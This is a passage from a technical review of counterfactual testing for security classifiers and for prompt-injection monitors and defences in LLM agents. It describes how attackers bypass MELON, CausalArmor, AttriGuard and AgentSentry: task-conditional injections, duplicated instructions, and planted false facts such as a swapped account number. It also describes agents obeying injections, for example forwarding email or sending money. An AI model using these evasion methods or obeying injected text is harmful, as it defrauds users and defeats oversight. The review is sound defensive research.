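Attackers also change inputs to create adversarial examples, but they search for a change that causes an error and discard the attempts that fail. A tester chooses the change beforehand and reports the result either way. *Counterfactual explanations* also involve a search, in this case for the smallest change that would alter a decision. One might show that a filter would have allowed an email if it had contained one fewer link. This describes how the filter treats emails similar to that one, but with no expected result to compare against, it isn't a test that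 the filter can pass or fail.

### From software testing to language models

*Metamorphic testing* is a software-engineering technique for testing programs when nobody knows the correct output. A tester may not know the shortest route between two towns, but if every road is two-way, a route planner should give the same distance in both directions. Likewise, a security company with millions of unlabelled files can repackage each one and count how often its detector's verdict changes. This measures only consistency, since a verdict can stay the same and be wrong both times.

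*Beyond Accuracy* (2020) adapted the idea to language-processing models in a method called CheckList. CheckList includes tests in which a change to the input should leave the prediction the same, tests in which a change should move the prediction in a stated direction, and simple examples that check one ability at a time.

A *contrast set* adds correct labels. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) defines it as a sample of labelled inputs within a small distance of an original, and counts a model as consistent only if it gets every input in the set right. On pairs of one malicious and one harmless file, a detector that flags everything has an accuracy of 50% but a consistency of zero. A detector that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would be consistent on only 66% of sets of four (0.9⁴).

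### Accidental features in security data

Security datasets often contain features that separate the classes by accident. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found this problem clearly present in a fifth of them. It was unclear whether some of the others had the problem, because their researchers hadn't tried to explain their models' decisions.

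In a large public collection of Android apps, most apps come from Google's store, but most of those flagged by at least ten antivirus products come from Chinese app stores. Arp and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese stores. It caught 96% of the malware. When they replaced the malware with 1,000 malicious apps from Google's store and trained again, it caught 85%. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.4% to 98.0%, because most of the apps were harmless.

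The address play.google.com was among the five features that counted most towards classifying an app as harmless. In a linear classifier, a feature's weight is how much the score changes when that feature alone is added, so the weight already gives the result of a counterfactual test. The address's weight also suggests an easy evasion, since a malware author can add the address to an app. The drop in detection between the two experiments is weaker evidence, because they used different malware, and malicious apps that got into Google's store may be better disguised.

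Arp and colleagues found a similar flaw in recorded traffic from a network of household devices infected by Mirai, a program that takes over such devices. All the harmless traffic seemed to stop when the attack began, and the number of packets rose sharply. A simple rule based only on the number of packets every ten seconds detected 99.6% of the attack traffic at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Kitsune, an intrusion detector made of neural networks, detected 88.2%. A detector could therefore do well on this data without learning anything else about the attack, though this doesn't prove that Kitsune relied on packet counts. A counterfactual test could check whether it did by slowing the attack to a normal rate or adding a harmless burst of traffic, such as a backup.

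The researchers did run such a test on models that identify a program's author from its style. Their data came from a programming competition in which many contestants pasted their own template into every entry, including code that the entry never used. Removing the unused code from the test files did not change the programs' behaviour, but it reduced the accuracy of two leading methods by 48%. When the researchers also removed it from the training files and retrained the models, accuracy was only 6% to 7% below the original level. The rest of the code therefore contained enough evidence to identify most authors, but the models had relied on the templates because they were easier to recognise.

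A phishing filter could have the same weakness if most of the phishing examples it was trained on imitated one bank. A tester could change the bank's name in each message and expect the same verdict, then replace the password request with a harmless notice and expect a different verdict.

### Edits to vulnerable code

Models that search source code for security flaws have had more counterfactual testing than most, because programmers know many ways to rewrite code without changing what it does. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) applied 16 such edits to 2,732 functions, using each edit wherever the code allowed it. The edits changed the verdicts of two detectors in 49% of cases, about as often from flawed to safe as from safe to flawed.

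Risse and Böhme tested six detectors with 11 code edits, such as renaming a function or adding a comment. Average accuracy on their main dataset fell by only 2.5 percentage points. But accuracy can stay almost the same when many verdicts change, because new errors can be offset by new correct verdicts. For example, if a detector gets 65 of 100 verdicts right, and an edit makes 26 of those wrong and 23 of the others right, 49 verdicts have changed but accuracy has fallen only to 62%. Testers should therefore count changed verdicts as well as errors.

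Adding edited code to the training data can restore some of the lost accuracy, but the benefit depends on which edits are used. When Risse and Böhme trained and tested detectors on the same edit, the detectors recovered 69% of the lost accuracy. When they trained on one edit and tested on another, the accuracy loss was 30% larger than with no edited training code. Training on a mixture of edits helped somewhat against an edit left out of the mixture.

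They also tested edits that should change the verdict, by pairing each vulnerable function with the version its developers had repaired. Average accuracy fell from 66% on the ordinary test to 43% on the pairs. A detector that gives both versions the same verdict is right about exactly one of them, so

accuracy on pairs = 0.5 + 0.5 × (share of pairs with both right − share with both wrong)

The detectors scored 43%, getting both versions wrong about 13 percentage points more often than they got both right. Risse and Böhme checked 100 functions labelled vulnerable and found that 23 had no flaw. Even if 23% of pairs contained two harmless functions, a perfect detector would still score about 88%.

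The ordinary tests had given little sign of this. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) reports that even a simple classifier can score highly using only the counts of words in a function, with no information about what the code does. Risse and Böhme's six detectors were all small by current standards, so recent language models may do better on the pairs.

### Clean twins and harmless look-alikes

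*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, October 2026) applied matched pairs to prompt-injection detection. It studied *linear probes*, which calculate a weighted sum of a language model's internal numbers as it processes text. A probe takes little extra computation because the model already produces those numbers, so developers can use it to screen every tool output and send suspicious ones to a slower check. Anthropic does this in many of its products.

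Researchers usually test a probe by comparing the moments just after an agent reads an injection with other moments in the same attacked conversations. On AgentDojo, probes reach an AUROC (also called ROC-AUC) of 0.97 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But injections on AgentDojo arrive at predictable points and make the tool output longer. Kale and Vishwanath built a classifier from seven numbers, such as the number of steps so far and the length of the latest output, and it reached 0.91 to 0.98 without using the model.

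They then collected about 23,000 runs for each of six open models from the Qwen, Nemotron, gpt-oss and Gemma families. For each attack in one standard format, they built several versions of what the agent reads at the same moment of the same task:

- The *clean twin* comes from a run of the same task with no injection.
- The *look-alike* keeps the attack's formatting but contains a harmless notice, for example that a meeting has moved.
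- The harmless instruction asks a human reader to do something ordinary, such as bring a laptop.
- The plain-text attack keeps the attacker's request but drops the formatting.

A clean run could also differ from the attacked run in ways other than the injection, because an agent can act differently each time it runs. The researchers checked this for four models by inserting the injection into the clean run, and 85% to 89% of the resulting prompts matched the attacked prompts token for token.

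The table gives the median share that the probes flagged across the six models at the default threshold. "Familiar" means applications used in training, with mostly new tasks, and "new" means applications not used in training.

| What the agent reads | Should the probe flag it? | Standard probe, familiar | Matched training, familiar | Standard probe, new | Matched training, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
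| Attack that fooled the agent | Yes | 100% | 99% | 100% | 88% |
| Plain-text attack | Yes | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |
| Clean twin | No | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alike | No | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction | No | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |

The standard probe flagged most of the clean twins, which contain nothing suspicious, so it was largely reacting to the stage of the conversation. Matched training added clean twins, look-alikes and plain-text attacks to the standard data. Some of the improvement came from the matched probe's slightly different classifier, since that classifier flagged 59% of twins in familiar applications when trained on the standard data.

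A further comparison shows that the matching matters. Adding clean twins to the standard training data reduced false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, whereas adding the same number of clean moments from other points in the conversation reduced them only to 45%.

If one tool output in a hundred contained an attack, the standard probe would flag about 315,000 of every million outputs for further checking in familiar applications, and the retrained probe would flag 74,000. At one second each, those checks would take 88 hours and 21 hours. But a developer can avoid most of these false alarms by raising the threshold until the probe flags only 1% of an application's normal outputs. At that setting, the standard probe caught 87% of the successful attacks in new applications, and the retrained probe caught 74%. A probe that fails the twin test can therefore still be useful if the developer can set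 its threshold on real traffic.

Retraining also removed only part of the shortcut. Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two attack formats that had no look-alikes in the probe's training data. In familiar applications, the probe flagged 49% of these notices, compared with 11% for the format it had trained on. Risse and Böhme's detectors had a similar problem with edits missing from their training.

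### Detecting an injection that the model obeys

An agent may read an injection and ignore it. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (October 2026), Gupta and Tembey of Operant AI tested whether detectors that look inside a model respond to the presence of an injection or to the model obeying it. They used two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it.

Each model received 2,000 attacks inside a fixed template with a task and some external content. A language model judged each response twice, and a third pass settled disagreements and doubtful cases. Qwen obeyed 800 of the attacks and Gemma 569. Gupta and Tembey compared both the obeyed and the ignored attacks with the same 1,000 harmless prompts, using five methods:

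- PIShield is a linear probe trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones.
- The J-lens probe translates the model's internal state into words and looks for concepts such as "injection" or "fraud".
- The exposure probe is the same kind as Kale and Vishwanath's standard probe.
- The role probe measures how closely the model's internal representation of the external text resembles that of a system message, which has more authority.
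- Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention has moved from the user's task to the external text.

Attention Tracker uses only the parts of the model whose attention shifts most during simple attacks. With A(task) and A(external) as the attention that each part pays to the two pieces of text, its score is

score = 1 − average of A(task) ÷ [A(task) + A(external)]

The table gives the AUROC for attacks that each model obeyed and ignored.

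| Method | Qwen, obeyed | Qwen, ignored | Gemma, obeyed | Gemma, ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens probe | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |

PIShield and the J-lens probe were better at detecting attacks that failed than those that succeeded. On Gemma, the J-lens probe was barely better than chance at detecting successful attacks. Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious injection is easy both to detect and to refuse, while a subtler one leaves less trace but influences the response more. In other work they cite, one probe separated injected from clean prompts perfectly but had an AUROC of only 0.707 for predicting which attacks would succeed, while a probe trained to predict success reached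 0.953.

Which of these a developer needs depends on the decision. An analyst would want to know about planted text in a program even if the agent ignored it, but a developer deciding whether to trust the agent's report needs to know whether the text influenced that report.

The obeyed and ignored attacks differ in wording, length and type, so comparing them isn't a counterfactual test. To get more successes, Gupta and Tembey also rewrote some failed attacks by adding text that presented the planted instruction as authoritative, and kept only the rewrites that worked. These rewrites make up 234 of Gemma's 569 successful attacks (41%) and none of its failures, so a detector that reacted to the added text would seem to detect obedience. The added text can't fully explain the results, since only 53 of Qwen's 800 successes were rewrites and all five methods gave results in the same direction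 on both models. A better test would pair each obeyed injection with a nearly identical one that the model ignored.

The study also sets no thresholds, so it gives no detection or false-alarm rates, and AUROC is a poor substitute for them. In Arp and colleagues' tests on vulnerable code, two models had almost the same AUROC (0.984 and 0.986), but at a false-positive rate of 2.9%, one detected 82% of the flaws and the other detected 96%.

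The exposure probe's results are relevant to the twin study. When trained on AgentDojo and tested on Gupta and Tembey's prompts, the probe had an overall AUROC of 0.836 on Qwen and 0.683 on Gemma, far below the near-perfect scores such probes get on AgentDojo itself. One would expect this drop if the probe had learned AgentDojo's conversations, but the models, attacks and prompt format also differed.

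### What a passed test leaves open

A counterfactual test covers only the factors that its author thought of. AgentDojo uses the same attacker's bank account in every banking attack, and one attacker's email address in the office and travel tasks. A probe could learn to recognise these details, and a clean twin wouldn't reveal this, because removing the injection removes them too. Kale and Vishwanath point this out but didn't test with fresh accounts. Testing on new applications is a partial check, since they don't share these accounts.

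Edits can also change more than the tester intended. The clean twin is shorter than the attack, so the classifier built from conversation statistics still distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.75. Look-alikes, which add text of similar length, reduced the AUROC to between 0.59 and 0.65. In code, an edit can change the correct label. Arp and colleagues found that, in one dataset, 115 of 116 memory buffers of size 32 were in safe code. A tester who wanted to know whether a detector had learned this pattern couldn't just shrink larger buffers to 32, because data that used to fit might then overflow.

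Removing the malicious part of a malware file may leave a program that no longer runs or has an unusual gap where the code was. If the detector still flags the file, it may be reacting to this damage. Testers can instead build the harmless version from source code, or remove the same amount of irrelevant code and see whether the verdict changes.

People can sometimes reasonably disagree about the expected result. Arp and colleagues note that a feature that is accidental in one setting can be a valid signal in another. For example, packing is weak evidence of malice if malware authors use it more often than legitimate companies do. A company might accept a somewhat higher score for a packed file, but not a rule that blocks all packed files.

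A detector can also pass a fixed set of tests and still fail on inputs that an attacker finds. Suppose a malware author has 20 harmless edits that he can apply or leave out in any combination. A tester can check each edit separately with 20 tests, but there are more than a million combinations (2²⁰), and the detector may fail only when several edits occur together. Neither of the October studies tested attacks optimised against the detectors, such as text that the agent obeys but that makes its internal state look harmless to a probe.

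## Can counterfactual tests stop an attack while the system is running?

A developer can also run counterfactual tests on an agent while it works. Just before the agent sends an email or deletes a file, software runs the model again with part of its input changed and compares the two proposed actions. If the comparison suggests an attack, the software can block the action.

A counterfactual test can change either the untrusted material or the user's request. Suppose a user asks for a summary of today's email, and one message contains an instruction to forward a password. The agent wouldn't forward anything if the test removed that message, but it might still forward the password if the test removed the user's request instead. Either result suggests that the message caused the action.

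### DataSentinel and MELON

DataSentinel's *known-answer check*, described earlier, flags any text that stops a separate model from repeating a secret word. The developer already knows what the model would answer without the suspicious text, so one run is enough. But this run doesn't include the agent's real task, so an attacker can get past the check with text that takes effect only during that task. Besides failing against adaptive attacks, DataSentinel hardly helped against fixed ones in *AttriGuard*'s tests. With Gemini 2.5 Flash running the agent, four standard attacks succeeded 14% of the time on average with DataSentinel and 17% with no defence.

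MELON tests the agent itself, by running it a second time without the user's request:

1. The agent works normally and proposes a tool call.
2. The agent runs again with the same tool outputs but with the user's request masked.
3. If the second run proposes much the same call, MELON concludes that the call came from the tool outputs and stops the agent.

MELON reduced the average success rate of the same four attacks to 0.3% on Gemini, but only from 15% to 10% on Llama 3.3 70B.

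An attacker who knows about the second run can write an instruction that applies only when the user's task is present. The masked run then proposes nothing suspicious, and the two runs differ just as they would for a legitimate action. Nasr and colleagues' attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with it. The AttriGuard paper, which proposes a rival defence, reports similar results from its own adaptive search, which succeeded in 82% of 61 cases with up to 200 queries per case and in 90% with up to 500. The median successful attack in the 200-query test needed about ten queries.

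### Leave-one-out attribution

MELON's comparison gives a yes or no. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, instead measured how much each part of the input contributed to an action. Their measure is *leave-one-out attribution*, the change in the log-probability of an action when one part of the input is removed:

Δ_X = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

Y is the proposed action, C is everything the model has read, and X is one part of C, such as the user's request or one tool's output. A large Δ means the model would be much less likely to propose the action without X.

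The table uses invented values for an agent that is about to send an email.

| What the model reads | Probability of sending the email | Δ for the missing part |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.80 | |
| Everything except the user's request | 0.60 | log(0.80 ÷ 0.60) ≈ 0.29 |
| Everything except the tool output | 0.01 | log(0.80 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 4.38 |

The email hardly depends on what the user asked for, but the agent would almost never send it without the tool output. CausalArmor flags a tool output when

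Δ_tool > Δ_user − τ

The developer chooses the margin τ. With τ = 0, CausalArmor flags any tool output that contributes more than the user's request, as in this example. With a larger τ, it flags more outputs. CausalArmor divides each Δ by the number of tokens in the action, so that one value of τ suits both short and long tool calls. This division doesn't change the result when τ is 0.

The whole procedure has five steps:

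1. Wait until the agent proposes a *privileged* action, meaning one with serious or irreversible effects, such as sending, writing or executing something.
2. Calculate Δ for the user's request and for each tool output.
3. If any output exceeds the limit, have a language model rewrite it without the instructions.
4. Delete the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading that output.
5. Let the agent choose its action again.

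Many commercial models don't reveal the probabilities that step 2 needs, so CausalArmor gets them from a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B. This works only if the two models react to the text in similar ways. An attacker who knows which small model the defender uses can optimise his text against it. Kim and colleagues therefore advise keeping the choice of model secret or changing it from time to time. Such secrecy is hard to rely on, for the reasons Kerckhoffs gave.

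Step 4 exists because an agent can continue an attack after the sanitiser removes the instruction. In one test, a user asked an agent to act on a landlord's notice containing a claim that a payment was needed to unlock the full document. The sanitiser removed the claim, but the agent had already written down that it must pay, and it sent the money. Without step 4, the average attack success rate across Kim and colleagues' AgentDojo tests rose from 0.3% to 1.8%.

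Kim and colleagues also tested CausalArmor in DoomArena, a test environment in which the agent serves customers of an online shop. A language model plays the attacker, reading the conversation and rewriting the product database, sometimes deleting information the agent needs. With Gemini 3 Pro as the agent's model, CausalArmor reduced the attack success rate from 88.87% to 3.65%, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 73.6% to 71.0%. The attacker tailors its text to the conversation, but Kim and colleagues don't describe it as knowing about CausalArmor or searching for ways around it, so the result doesn't show how CausalArmor would do against an adaptive attack.

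### What CausalArmor's guarantee assumes

Kim and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the attacker's chances:

P(attack succeeds) ≤ T × M × e^−(β + γ)

T is the number of steps in the task and M is the number of malicious actions available. The other two quantities come from the proof's assumptions:

- If the cleaned tool output is taken away completely, the model still prefers the correct action to every malicious one. The difference in log-probability is at least β, which is above zero.
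- The cleaned tool output contributes more to the correct action than to any malicious one. The difference in Δ is at least γ, which is also above zero.

An action's log-probability is, by the definition of Δ, its log-probability without the tool output plus the output's Δ. The two margins therefore add, so each malicious action is at most e^−(β + γ) times as likely as the correct one. Summing the probabilities over M actions and T steps gives the limit.

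Suppose a task has ten steps and there are five malicious actions. The limit is about 0.2% if β + γ = 10 and 34% if β + γ = 5. If β + γ = 3, it is above 100%, which makes it useless. Kim and colleagues don't measure either margin directly. They support the assumption about β by noting that good models complete most harmless tasks. But the proof requires the model to prefer the correct action at every step, and the three models they tested on AgentDojo completed between 54% and 93% of harmless tasks without a defence.

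The assumption about β can also fail when the model is working properly. If a user asks an agent to pay Alice, and only the tool output contains her account number, a model without that output can't propose the correct payment and may have no preference for the correct action.

The assumption about γ amounts to assuming that the sanitiser works, but earlier tests showed that attackers can get past sanitisers. If CausalArmor doesn't flag the injected text, it cleans nothing, so γ can't be above zero and the guaranteed limit doesn't apply.

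An attacker might cause such a miss by placing the same instruction in two tool outputs. Removing either output leaves the instruction in the other, so the probability of the action might fall only from 0.80 to 0.79. Each output would then have a Δ of about 0.01, well below the 0.29 for the user's request, and CausalArmor would flag neither. Removing both together would expose the attack, but leave-one-out attribution removes only one at a time.

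Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could spread influence over several passages. They argue that this is difficult, because most attacks on AgentDojo still depended on one decisive passage, and they suggest testing groups of passages in future. They also say that CausalArmor should not be the only protection.

### AttriGuard

Removing a whole tool output takes away facts as well as instructions. AttriGuard instead rewrites the output so that the facts remain but the text no longer gives orders. It then checks whether the agent would still propose the same tool call:

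1. The agent reads the original text and proposes a tool call.
2. A language model rewrites the tool outputs. It turns code-like structures into ordinary sentences, and commands into statements about what the text says. A stricter setting also weakens any reasons given for an action.
3. The agent runs again on the rewritten outputs. AttriGuard keeps all its earlier actions the same, because two independent runs would soon differ for harmless reasons.
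4. If the second run proposes the identical call, AttriGuard allows it. If the second run doesn't use that tool, AttriGuard blocks the call.
5. If the second run uses the same tool with different details, a language model judges whether the original call fits the user's request.

Rewriting loses details, which is a drawback if the agent always works from the rewritten text. In one set of tests in *AttriGuard*, an agent that did so completed 62% of harmless tasks, compared with 71% when it used the rewritten text only for checking. Weaker rewriting that changed only the code-like structures was unsafe, as 12% of attacks succeeded.

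With the normal settings, none of the four standard attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against Gemini or Llama. The developers excluded 62 of the 944 attack cases. In those cases, either the attacker only wanted to change what the agent wrote, or the user had let untrusted material completely decide the agent's action, for example by telling the agent to do everything on a to-do list the attacker could edit.

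The developers ran the adaptive test with the stricter setting on 61 randomly chosen cases. The table shows attack success rates with Gemini 2.5 Flash. PromptArmor is the sanitiser described earlier.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive, 200 queries | Adaptive, 500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | 0% | 82% | 90% |
| PromptArmor | 0% | 30% | 31% |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 6.6% | 6.6% |

AttriGuard did much better than its rivals, and the larger budget didn't help the attacker. But the attacker's 6.6% success rate is based on only four successes in 61 cases, and by the Clopper–Pearson method the true rate for this attacker could be as high as 16%. On Llama the attacker succeeded in six cases. AttriGuard's developers also designed the attack, so other researchers might find a stronger one.

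In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested AttriGuard from outside. They built 24 cases, each pairing an action the user had authorised with a similar one the user hadn't, such as a payment to someone else. They ran each kind of action through AttriGuard 240 times.

| What happened to the action | Authorised | Unauthorised |
|---|---|---|
| Passed automatically because the second run matched | 70 | 138 |
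| Went to the judge | 169 | 101 |
| Blocked by the judge | 112 (66% of those judged) | 86 (85% of those judged) |
| Blocked in total | 113 (47%) | 87 (36%) |

The judge was stricter with unauthorised actions, but fewer of them reached it. In more than half of the unauthorised cases, the second run proposed the same action, so AttriGuard let it through. The difference in the totals could be due to chance, but there is still no sign that AttriGuard blocked unauthorised actions more often than authorised ones. These cases were artificial, so they can't show how often the problem would occur in real use.

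AttriGuard looked better when Ahad and colleagues let an agent finish its work. They ran 14 tasks five times each, with a tool output that contradicted the user. The unauthorised result occurred in 17 of the 70 runs without AttriGuard and in two of the 70 with it. AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised actions, and in 12 of those cases the agent went on to do what the user wanted. It also blocked nine authorised actions, and in all nine cases the user never got the result they wanted.

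The researchers also found a fault in the version they tested. After certain blocks, the agent's next tool calls skipped the usual check. Of 168 privileged calls, 18 skipped it, and two of those 18 produced the unauthorised result. A small code change fixed the problem, which may not exist in other versions. The fault shows that developers have to test what happens after a block as well as the decision to block.

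### AgentSentry's four replays

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines changes to the user's request with changes to the tool output. Each time a tool returns something, AgentSentry can replay the agent's next step in four versions and compare them, without carrying out any of the proposed actions.

| Replay | User's request | Tool output |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
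| Masked | Replaced by a probe | Unchanged |
| Masked and cleaned | Replaced by a probe | Instructions removed |
| Original and cleaned | Unchanged | Instructions removed |

The probe prompts the model to check whether the tool output contains text meant to direct the agent. If it does, the model must quote that text and name the action it calls for. Ordinary code then deletes exactly the quoted words to produce the cleaned version.

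AgentSentry calculates two main scores. Let p(a) be the share of runs of a replay in which the agent proposes action *a*:

action score = p(pending action) in the original replay − p(pending action) in the original and cleaned replay

probe score = p(action named by the probe) in the masked replay − p(same action) in the masked and cleaned replay

Zhang and colleagues ran each replay once, so each share was 0 or 1. AgentSentry raises an alarm when both scores are above zero, which happens when the agent's pending action and the action named by the probe both disappear once the quoted words are removed. Two further rules are meant to detect slower attacks. One tracks the scores over three successive tool outputs, and the other checks whether the agent now proposes an action that an earlier probe found.

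In one example, a user asked for a lunch appointment, and a calendar entry contained an instruction to read the user's email, forward it to the attacker and delete the evidence. The probe found the instruction immediately. But the agent's next two actions were to look up a contact and create the appointment, and AgentSentry allowed both because the agent still proposed them after the instruction was removed. The agent then proposed reading the unread email. It did not propose this with the instruction removed, so AgentSentry stopped the action.

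After an AgentSentry alarm, the agent continues with the cleaned text instead of stopping. The agent completed 92% of 560 attacked office tasks this way. When the researchers made AgentSentry stop at each alarm, the share fell to 55%. No attack succeeded in either version.

### Results from rival teams

Zhang and colleagues tested all these defences except DataSentinel on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen3-Max. The table shows the lowest and highest of the three models' results, each averaged over three kinds of fixed attack.

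| Defence | Attack success rate | Harmless tasks in which it intervened | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26–39% | 0% | 40–58% |
| MELON | 1–2% | 14–24% | 28–41% |
| CausalArmor | 12–13% | 45–66% | 48–56% |
| AttriGuard | 2–7% | 21–26% | 68–75% |
| AgentSentry | 0% | 2–5% | 72–82% |

CausalArmor did far worse in Zhang and colleagues' tests than in its developers' own, which found attack success rates of at most 0.6% on AgentDojo. The two teams used different models and partly different attacks. Ahad and colleagues couldn't find released code for the part of CausalArmor they wanted to examine, so they rebuilt it from the paper. If Zhang and colleagues did the same, small differences in their version could have affected the results. Teams also tend to put more work into tuning their own defence than rival ones. None of this shows which figures are right, but developers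 shouldn't expect CausalArmor's published attack success rates to carry over to another agent.

Interventions also disrupt tasks less under some defences than others. CausalArmor rewrites a tool output and lets the agent continue, so a false alarm does not necessarily stop it from finishing the task. With GPT-4o, CausalArmor intervened in 58% of harmless tasks, but their completion rate fell only from 78% to 71%. With Qwen3-Max, the rate fell more, from 86% to 69%.

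AgentSentry stopped all 949 attacks on each model, which gives an upper limit of 0.39% on the success rate of attacks of this kind. Zhang and colleagues then built a harder test of 96 longer tasks, in which the attacker's text took effect only after a delay, was hidden in the agent's memory or was spread over as many as 24 items. Eleven of the 96 attacks succeeded against AgentSentry, compared with 37 against CausalArmor and 71 against AttriGuard. AgentSentry did worst when the injected text was far from the action it caused, because the words to remove were then harder to find.

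They also designed 36 attacks to exploit particular parts of AgentSentry. Only 19 of these worked on an agent with no defence, and two of the 19 got past AgentSentry. With so few cases, the true bypass rate could be from 1% to 33%. In *PIPETTE*'s terms, these attacks were defence-adaptive but not iterative-adaptive, because they were prepared variants, not the results of a search that used failed attempts to improve later ones. MELON also did well on fixed attacks before outside researchers ran such a search. Ahad and colleagues' outside test of AttriGuard wasn't iterative-adaptive either, since it used one fixed instruction that they say is not a worst-case attack.

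### What the extra runs cost

All these methods make the agent slower, even when nobody is attacking it. AgentSentry increased the average time for a harmless task from 17 to 38 seconds and used 2.5 times as many tokens. With the same slowdown, a company whose agents handled 10,000 alerts a day would need about 58 more hours of running time each day. Agents can work in parallel, so the main effect would usually be more computing rather than more delay.

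CausalArmor needs less computation because it checks only privileged actions and uses a small model. In its developers' tests, harmless tasks took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as with no defence. But each alarm requires a call to the sanitiser, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that with many alarms the overhead approaches that of sanitising everything. If CausalArmor really intervened in half of all harmless tasks, it would lose much of this advantage. AttriGuard took nearly three times as long as an undefended agent, although its developers measured this on tasks under attack.

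A developer could save time by testing only the actions that matter. An agent that reads 30 log files and then isolates one computer from the network might need only one check, just before the isolation. But this could miss an attack that does harm through a series of actions that each look minor. In some of Zhang and colleagues' longer tasks, the agent sent an authorised email to the right person but included information that it shouldn't have collected.

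### False facts

Both attacks that got past AgentSentry in the adaptive test gave the agent false information instead of an instruction. The tool output presented the wrong recipient as an ordinary detail, and the agent used it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Alice, and an attacker has changed her account number in the file where the agent looks it up. Each method described here would have trouble:

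- MELON's second run has no request to pay anyone, so it doesn't propose the payment, and the original payment looks legitimate.
- CausalArmor may flag the file, but its sanitiser has orders to keep relevant facts, and the account number is one.
- AttriGuard's rewriting preserves the number, so the second run proposes the identical payment.
- AgentSentry's probe finds no instruction to quote, so there is nothing to clean and the replays show no difference.

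Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that replays can't show whether a plausible value is true. AgentSentry stopped three other attacks that used false recipients, but only because the surrounding text still read like an instruction.

Ahad and colleagues showed that making the tests more sensitive to facts would create false alarms. Each of their 24 cases had two versions, in which the agent took the same authorised action with the same details. In one version, the user supplied a particular detail, such as Alice's correct account number, and in the other, the agent got it from a legitimate tool. They calculated a leave-one-out score like CausalArmor's with Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. With both models, all 24 actions looked more like attacks when the detail came from the tool.

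Unauthorised actions did look worse on average, so the score contains some useful information. But getting a correct detail from a tool changed the score about twice as much as replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one. No threshold could separate the two kinds of action well:

| Threshold | Scoring model | Authorised actions flagged | Unauthorised actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
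| τ = 0 | Llama | 63% | 75% |
| τ = 0 | Gemma | 73% | 92% |
| Strict enough to flag no authorised action | Llama | 0% | 25% |
| Strict enough to flag no authorised action | Gemma | 0% | 38% |

These cases were built to isolate the problem, so the percentages don't predict false-positive rates in ordinary use. But the cases suggest one possible reason CausalArmor intervened in so many harmless tasks in Zhang and colleagues' tests. An agent that looks things up depends on what it finds, and leave-one-out attribution measures that dependence whether or not the user wanted it.

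Ahad and colleagues also tried AgentWatcher, a monitor that applies written rules to the text that influenced an action. When the outside text was consistent with the user's request, AgentWatcher flagged four of 24 authorised actions and 21 of 24 unauthorised ones. When the outside text contradicted the request, it flagged all 48 actions. It detected a problem with the text, but it also flagged agents that had ignored it and done as the user asked.

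The researchers conclude that a guardrail needs a separate check on what the user has authorised. For example, a developer could write a rule that the agent may pay only accounts already in the user's address book. This would block a payment to the false account number without any replay, as long as the attacker couldn't change the address book.

### When the untrusted material is the evidence

A security analyst agent depends on untrusted material even more than an office assistant does. When a user asks whether a file is malicious, the request is the same whatever the answer, so only the file can give the agent a reason to choose "malicious" over "harmless". A test for whether untrusted material determined the verdict will therefore be positive for every competent analysis.

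A narrower test is more useful. Crawford and McClure planted text in programs to make an agent misdescribe them. A developer could remove only the text that seems to address the agent, leave the code unchanged, and check whether the verdict changes. If the file is judged harmless with the text and malicious without it, the system shouldn't rely on the "harmless" verdict. AgentSentry's cleaning is closest to this test because it deletes only the quoted words. AttriGuard's rewriting would turn an order to call the file harmless into a statement that the file contains text calling it harmless, which an analyst agent could reasonably weigh as evidence.

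Whether these defences can check a verdict also depends on its form. CausalArmor checks only privileged tool calls, and AttriGuard's scope excludes attacks that change only the agent's text, so neither would check an agent that wrote "this file is harmless" in a report. AgentSentry can compare written answers, and in one travel task it kept a planted hotel recommendation out of the agent's reply. But it counts almost any change of wording as a different answer, so two reports with the same verdict would rarely match. A developer could avoid both problems by making the agent submit its verdict through a tool that accepts only fixed choices, such as "release", "quarantine" or "send for review". The defences could then treat the submission as a privileged action.

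That still leaves false facts. A malware author can name a well-known company in the file's version information, give functions misleading names, or include text strings copied from legitimate software. An intruder who controls a computer can write false entries in its logs. None of this is an instruction to the agent, and a legitimate file could contain the same information.

Leave-one-out attribution can at least help an analyst see what the verdict depends on. If removing the company's name changes "harmless" to "malicious", the agent has relied on a claim that anyone could make. The analyst can then check the file's digital signature, which is much harder to fake than a name.

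## Do the three defences work better together?

The three defences have different weaknesses, so a developer could run all three and hope that one stops attacks the others miss. How well this works depends on how often the same attack gets past all of them.

### A combined design

For a component that checks files, the steps could run in this order:

1. Normalise the file. Software rejects malformed input, zeroes unused bytes and takes out text that addresses the AI. It keeps the original and records what it removed.
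2. Score the cleaned copy with several models, and calculate both the probability that the file is malicious and the uncertainty.
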